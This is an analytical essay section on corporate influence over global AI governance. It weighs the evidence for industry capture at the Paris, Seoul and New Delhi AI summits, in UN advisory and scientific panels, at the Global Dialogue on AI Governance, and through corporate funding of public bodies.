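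The best figures on who ran a summit's programme come from New Delhi. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed the 793 public events on the schedule. He found that government bodies were involved in organising about 40 per cent of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. In a rough keyword search, he also found that words such as "innovation" and "growth" were common across the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenaries.

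These figures point first to the host state, because government bodies had the largest share and the government also accredited sessions run by others. The government had its own reasons to avoid talk of surveillance, and Gupta spends much of the article on Modi's use of the summit to promote himself. Business still had a large share, at 35 per cent, and Gupta says that chambers of commerce were both sponsors and "intellectual architects". But Gupta counted organisers, so the figures can't show whether companies persuaded the government to leave a subject out. He also wrote the day before the summit opened, so he could only analyse the plan.

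### Platform and sponsorship

Companies can gain from a summit without changing its agenda, because appearing beside presidents makes them look like partners in government. The New Delhi summit had a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary", and Gupta notes that labour leaders and human-rights defenders had no equivalent. He argues that this gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments". ESCR-Net objects to multistakeholderism in almost the same words. But appearing as equals at a summit gives companies less power than negotiating as equals would, and only governments signed the New Delhi declaration. More than 90 did, including the United States and China.

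At the Paris summit, Macron launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with Google and Salesforce among its "core partners". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that the foundation would need many sources of funding to avoid corporate capture. Her colleague Andrew Strait wanted to know who would sit on its board. The foundation's funding and board are the right things to watch, but these warnings are about the future and are not evidence that Google or Salesforce has steered a grant.

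The most detailed complaint about who gets a platform concerns AI for Good, an annual conference in Geneva run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The conference is separate from the AI summit series. Abeba Birhane, who leads the research group AIAL, gave a keynote there in July 2025. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, Birhane (2025) counted 82 speakers on the main stage, including 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Industry was the largest group but not a majority, because the other 37 speakers came from outside these three groups.

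Birhane writes that two hours before her talk, organisers told her to change it, although they had had her slides for a week. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, and replaced "genocide" with "war crimes". *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), an interview published two days after the talk, also describes the changes requested to slides about companies. Birhane took out a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. The organisers also wanted her to drop a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" above the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco, or to add hundreds of other logos so that it didn't single those companies out. When she refused, they told her she couldn't speak, but relented about ten minutes later. She thinks they changed their minds because another speaker had suggested calling *The New York Times*.

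The ITU told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding the cuts.

Birhane concluded that the ITU wanted to protect business. The request about the logos supports her conclusion, since it would have hidden which companies she was accusing. The cuts about Gaza fit another explanation at least as well, because a UN agency answers to governments and tends to avoid offending them. Nobody has reported that a company complained, but organisers may have protected sponsors on their own initiative. That would still be corporate influence, but Carpenter and Moss's definition would not cover it because it requires the industry itself to act.

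### The Seoul commitments

Most summit declarations are too vague to test, but the voluntary commitments that companies made at Seoul are specific enough to test against the three questions for judging capture. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining both. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy" a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

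Whether this departed from the public interest depends on what it is compared with. The commitments fell short of their own stated aim. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework about 18 months later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the other 12 signatories' frameworks against 65 criteria, gave them low marks, and found the promises so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. The public still gained something compared with having no commitments, and the outcome looks like a loss only if binding rules were a realistic alternative.

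Companies did help bring about the outcome. They signed the commitments, and the thresholds closely resemble the scaling policies that, by ControlAI's account, companies had been promoting before Bletchley. A critic could reasonably say that the companies failed to win governments over to these policies in November but succeeded in May. But ControlAI gives no evidence, such as a meeting, letter or draft, that any company asked governments to accept promises in place of law.

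The charge is weakest on whether the result would have been different without the companies. Seven months before the Seoul summit, which his government co-led, Sunak said that the UK would not rush to regulate AI. He called this "a point of principle" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. By the time of the summit, the government also had recent evidence that voluntary promises can fail. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a *Politico* report that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the responsible department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

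Governments' reluctance probably explains why the commitments were voluntary better than company pressure at the summit does. Companies may have helped make Sunak reluctant in the first place, but showing this would require evidence from before October 2023, and more from within the UK government than from the Seoul summit.

### Counting capture in the news

AIAL has made the broadest attempt to document capture around the summits. Birhane and six co-authors listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were influence over debate and evasion of the law. Companies and officials most often justified such conduct by arguing that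 regulation stifles innovation, which they did in 16 of the articles.

The team drew 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, it searched Google News for articles on AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK, in three periods around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team got 24,629 results and kept only the 683 Reuters articles with certain words in the title. It then picked out 181 that looked relevant and sampled 75 of them. AIAL's online summary says that all 100 articles in the sample date from around these events, but the paper says so only of the 75.

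The choice of articles affects the results. The filter's title words included "Nvidia", "OpenAI", "Musk", "Google" and "Meta", so it favoured stories about companies. The 25 forum articles came from a collection that the team had deliberately built around regulation and capture, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The Reuters figures are the better guide, and the researchers still found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 Reuters articles.

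Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This method is legitimate, but the figure of 249 depends heavily on those discussions, and another pair of readers might well reach a different number.

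Some of the categories also define "capture" too broadly. A company that ignores copyright law may have broken the law, but it hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator. The articles cover AI policy in general around the time of the summits, so many of the instances have nothing to do with what happened at one. Birhane and her co-authors do not claim to measure how much capture occurs, or whether any mechanism changed a rule. Their list is a useful guide to what to look for, but their call to treat capture as "an emergency" needs other evidence.

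### Whether civil society should attend

Before the New Delhi summit, AI Now asked in print, "Should we even engage?" It questioned whether summits were worth the effort, since campaigns against AI companies seemed to work best in national politics and local fights over data centres. It also worried that summits make voluntary promises look like progress while companies carry on as before. Campaigners who attend may add to that impression. Food campaigners had faced the same choice over the UN Food Systems Summit.

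AI Now did not boycott the New Delhi summit. It thought the summit's themes, such as "democratisation", gave critics an opening to argue about who controls AI. On the evening of the leaders' day, it co-hosted a gathering that Access Now (2026) said "steps away from the formal summit agenda". Earlier, it had signed the open letter against the Bletchley summit and then sent Kak to attend.

The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights body that brings together tech companies, academics and campaigners, prefers to reform the summits. According to its *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), it ran one of the largest official satellite events with a Delhi research centre. Its leaders and colleagues from the centre later described a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from decisions. They want a standing framework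 for the summit series, a way to check whether governments and companies keep their promises, and sessions where all sides deliberate together. Because the initiative has companies among its members, it was always likely to favour talks that include them, but its account of what went wrong in New Delhi is almost as critical as AI Now's.

Whether a small group should spend its money on attending summits or on a campaign at home depends on how much summit texts matter later. If the texts are forgotten within a year, the campaign is probably the better choice. But Stelling and colleagues report that reporting requirements in new legislation are incorporating the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. Groups that missed the discussion there now have to argue over a template that companies helped to write. This is a fairly strong reason to attend the next summit, in Geneva in 2027,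 provided the Swiss hosts let such groups in before governments and companies have settled the text.

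## Companies in UN advisory bodies and AI partnerships

In March 2021 civil-society organisations asked António Guterres to drop his plan for a new UN body on digital policy. More than 170 groups joined the appeal, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*, which described the danger as "Big Tech governing Big Tech". The groups objected to giving companies seats on the body and letting them fund it. Critics have since made both objections to the UN's work on AI.

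### The 2021 open letter

Guterres had proposed the body in his 2020 "Roadmap for Digital Cooperation". It would build on the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy but don't make it. In the full letter, in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*, the signatories accepted that companies can sit as equals in a body that plans a discussion forum. But the new body would also "address urgent issues" and pass policy recommendations to decision-makers. Because the UN had no other body for making digital policy, the signatories expected these recommendations to become global norms. An Indian tech workers' union, the All India IT and ITeS Employees' Union, called the plan "capture of regulation by those it seeks to regulate".

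The letter is less convincing about money. It says that the main proposal for the body linked seats to providing funds, and it hints at "pay to play". The evidence is a sentence in which a working group predicted that senior members would probably have "a bigger incentive" to fund the forum's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". The planners therefore hoped that seats would attract money, but they did not propose making payment a condition of getting one.

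The UN went ahead with a weaker version. In August 2022 Guterres appointed a Leadership Panel for the forum, and its members chose Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president and one of the internet's inventors, as chair. The panel gives advice, promotes the forum and helps raise money for it. Big Tech did get a prominent place, as the critics expected, but the panel has not become the global policymaker they feared.

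### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

The same roadmap proposed an advisory body on AI, which Guterres set up in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. He chose its members from governments' nominations and a public call, which together produced more than 2,000 names by the UN's count. During the call, 28 organisations complained in a letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the UN had allowed only three weeks for nominations, had not explained how it would judge a candidate's "suitability", and had said only that it "may" include civil society.

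The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists 39 people, including members from civil society such as Abeba Birhane, who later clashed with the organisers of AI for Good. Five members, about 13 per cent, worked for technology companies: James Manyika of Google, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Eight held posts in governments or parliaments.

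A headcount can understate companies' influence, though. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, a Spanish government minister. Job titles also leave out investments. The list describes Jaan Tallinn only as the co-founder of a research centre on existential risk, but he had also led an early funding round for Anthropic.

All members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI served "in their personal capacity", according to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Manyika is a Google executive, but nothing he agreed to as a member committed Google. The rule does little about conflicts of interest, because an executive on the body still has a salary, and probably shares, that depend on the company.

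The recommendations don't seem to follow companies' wishes closely. The body considered a new international agency with powers to inspect AI systems and enforce rules, but decided against proposing one for the time being. That decision did not clearly favour industry, since OpenAI's leaders had argued in May 2023 that the world would eventually need such an inspectorate for superintelligent AI. The advisory body similarly concluded that an agency might become necessary if the risks grew. It said it was cautious because governments had not shown "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation.

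The proposed global fund for AI, which would help poorer countries get computing power and data, was more favorable to companies. It would accept in-kind contributions from them, and its board would include members from the private sector, governments, civil society and UN agencies, as well as philanthropists. The 2021 letter opposed a similar mix of corporate money and seats for companies. The advisory body asked for independent oversight, but a cloud provider on the board could still help decide whether the fund rents cloud services or builds public computers.

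The body criticised corporate power more bluntly than governments did. Although one of its co-chairs was a Google executive, it wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified". McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, points out that such concerns were largely missing from the Global Digital Compact, which governments went on to adopt in September 2024. Companies may have lobbied those governments, but they would not have needed seats on a UN panel to do so.

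### The Scientific Panel on AI

The advisory body also recommended a scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. It reports annually on research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can inform policy but not prescribe it.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the UN chooses the members of its scientific panel on AI. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the Assembly appoints them. UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. The first call drew more than 2,600 applicants. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed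 the applicants independently. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

The limit on affiliations stops any one company from holding many seats on the panel, but does not limit the number held by companies as a group. Going by the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, six members work for companies that develop AI: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, the Russian bank Sberbank and the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. That is 15 per cent of the panel, a slightly higher share than on the advisory body. A few others run or helped to found smaller technology firms, but most members are academics.

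Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. It also doesn't specify who should assess them or when a member should stand aside. It would therefore not prevent a Microsoft employee who had disclosed her job from helping to write a passage about Microsoft.

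The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the UN (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report had not shown how the panel secures that independence. Dignum had been a member of the advisory body that proposed the panel. The panel's report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or the interests individual members declared.

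Tucker and colleagues add that "this is not evidence of capture" and ask for the information that would let outsiders check. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer a public database and a standing committee that could require members to stand aside. They would also pool donations so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

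Companies can also influence the panel through the evidence it uses. The panel warns in its report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues note that the report relies heavily on developers' benchmark scores and related forecasts. This would be a problem even if no panel member had ever worked for a company. It is also hard to avoid because private firms produce 91 per cent of notable AI models, according to the report. The panel can explain how it allows for the bias, but only governments can compel companies to release better data.

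In September 2026, the dispute turned to the panel's donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor who once funded a company does not necessarily act for it, so it matters whether the donor still has a stake in the company and whether a panel member depends on the donor's money. Published declarations of interest would make both easier to check.

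Some governments distrust the panel for other reasons. A US delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen it, and said that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The panel's only Russian member works for Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, so it would be hard to separate the company's interests from the government's in his case.

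The UN replies in its *FAQ* that members serve in a personal capacity, disclose their interests and do not need UN approval for their findings. The secretariat, which the UN's digital office coordinates, supports the panel but does not direct its scientific work. These are sensible protections against interference by UN officials, but they do not answer the request to see what members have declared.

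### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that the same resolution created. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, it had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. Its two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary, so a company or campaign group can expect to influence, at most, the agenda for later talks.

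*Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026), which the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) coordinated, asked governments to invest in energy, data centres and skills, to let data flow across borders, and to keep rules flexible and proportionate to risk. It also called for "market-driven standards" and for partnerships between government and business to be "at the centre" of efforts to spread AI.

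The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil-society groups from developing countries, issued a very different joint statement. Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that they wanted a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously threatens people's rights, including spyware and systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or bodies. They also called for the UN to adopt its proposed treaty on business and human rights "without delay".

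Both sides wanted poorer countries to have more computing power, but they disagreed about who should control it. The business statement relies on private investment and public-private partnerships. The coalitions proposed a public facility for researchers in developing countries, which CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* describes as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The coalitions also thought a single set of rules for cross-border data flows would hurt developing countries.

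Access Now, a digital-rights group, spoke at the Dialogue's session on human rights. Its *Oral Statement* (2026) blamed "a handful of companies" for putting the acceleration of AI ahead of everything else. But much of what the group asked for would restrict governments at least as much as companies. It wanted binding rules on surveillance technology and a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of international humanitarian law.

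The Manushya Foundation, an Asian human-rights group, published the harshest statement, though it was responding to the Scientific Panel's report, not the Dialogue. It accused the panel of documenting the concentration of wealth in AI while avoiding the question of who owns the technology, and demanded that the UN "stop treating Big Tech as partners for change". The complaint that the panel offers modest remedies for the problems it describes is fair. But the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, and that, rather than corporate influence, explains some of its restraint.

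CADE, a civil-society project, lists the recurring themes of the co-chairs' summary. They include the protection of human rights and children, and calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, but not a moratorium. Business had also asked for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, but those countries had their own reasons to want the investment. In 2025, when governments were negotiating the terms of the Dialogue, the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, had already called for capacity-building to be a priority, so the co-chairs could have written much the same summary without the business statement.

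### Disagreement within civil society

Civil-society groups that worry about corporate power disagree about who should run these forums. The signatories of the 2021 letter wanted governments to make digital policy, for much the same reasons ESCR-Net gives against multistakeholderism. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, also worries about governments having too much control.

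Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticised changes made during the negotiations over the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. One draft had included an independent committee to help choose the panel's members and had opened the whole Dialogue to non-governmental groups. The next draft gave governments more control over appointments and limited other participants to a single plenary segment. Global Partners Digital called this "a clear regression" and asked for a Dialogue that neither states nor companies could dominate. Governments did not restore the committee in the final resolution, although the Dialogue remained formally open to "all relevant stakeholders".

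The 28 organisations that wrote to the UN about the advisory body in 2023 also took this side of the argument, asking it to "reiterate its commitment to multistakeholderism". None of them was among the 16 groups that first signed the 2021 letter. During negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a contributor to a mailing list run by ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, disputed the claim that existing internet governance was inclusive. The contributor called that description "aspirational" and argued that it ignored the power of the big platforms.

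Both sides have good reason for their fears. A group whose government jails journalists can't expect that government to represent it at the UN. Small countries, meanwhile, could lose the protection that Fakhri argued they have in talks between governments.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the groups were partly arguing about different kinds of body. The 2021 signatories did not object to a multistakeholder forum for discussion, which is mostly what the Dialogue is. Global Partners Digital wanted outsiders to help choose scientists and take part in debates, which is far less than giving companies a vote on international law. The two groups would disagree more sharply if the Dialogue began to produce rules, since Global Partners Digital opposes outcomes that states negotiate alone.

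### Money from companies

A company may be able to influence a public body without having a seat on it if the body depends on the company's money. In May 2017 Microsoft promised the UN human rights office $5 million as part of a five-year partnership. The work included a dashboard called Rights View, which would bring together data on possible abuses so that staff could respond sooner. Microsoft presented the partnership as part of a global company's responsibility to help solve the world's problems, and the office welcomed it as a constructive way to work with business.

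ESCR-Net cites the grant as an example of the corporate money it wants the UN to give up. Whatever either side intended, the grant creates a conflict of interest, because the office promotes human-rights standards for companies and may have to criticise its own donor.

However, Microsoft's money averaged only $1 million a year, while the office was raising well over $100 million a year in voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, so losing it would not have done much damage. The software might have created more dependence, because an office that organises its work around a donor's technology can't easily replace it. The office also announced the donor, the amount and the purpose, which is more than the Scientific Panel's report disclosed about its funders. To show capture as well as a conflict of interest, critics would need an example of a time when the office treated Microsoft leniently.

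Current AI, the foundation that Macron launched at the Paris summit, began with commitments of $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its funders include governments, philanthropic foundations, Google and Salesforce. Its founders argue that pooled funding can pay for AI that serves the public and that the market would not produce. Current AI does not regulate anyone, so the companies could not use it to weaken a rule directly, but they could influence which projects get money.

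The headline total does not separate the companies' contributions from everyone else's or show whether a core partner helps choose the grants. A partner that gives money but has no vote on how to spend it is much less of a concern than one with a seat on the board.

Companies might also benefit from a fund even if they don't choose which projects get grants. If Google gave a fund $20 million in cloud credits, for example, the projects that used them would build their systems on Google's cloud, and many would stay and pay once the credits ran out. McNeil similarly objects that the UN's proposed global fund could give countries more access to AI while leaving them dependent on the companies that supply it. Cash that projects could spend with any supplier would avoid most of this problem, so a fund should disclose whether its corporate partners gave money or their own products.
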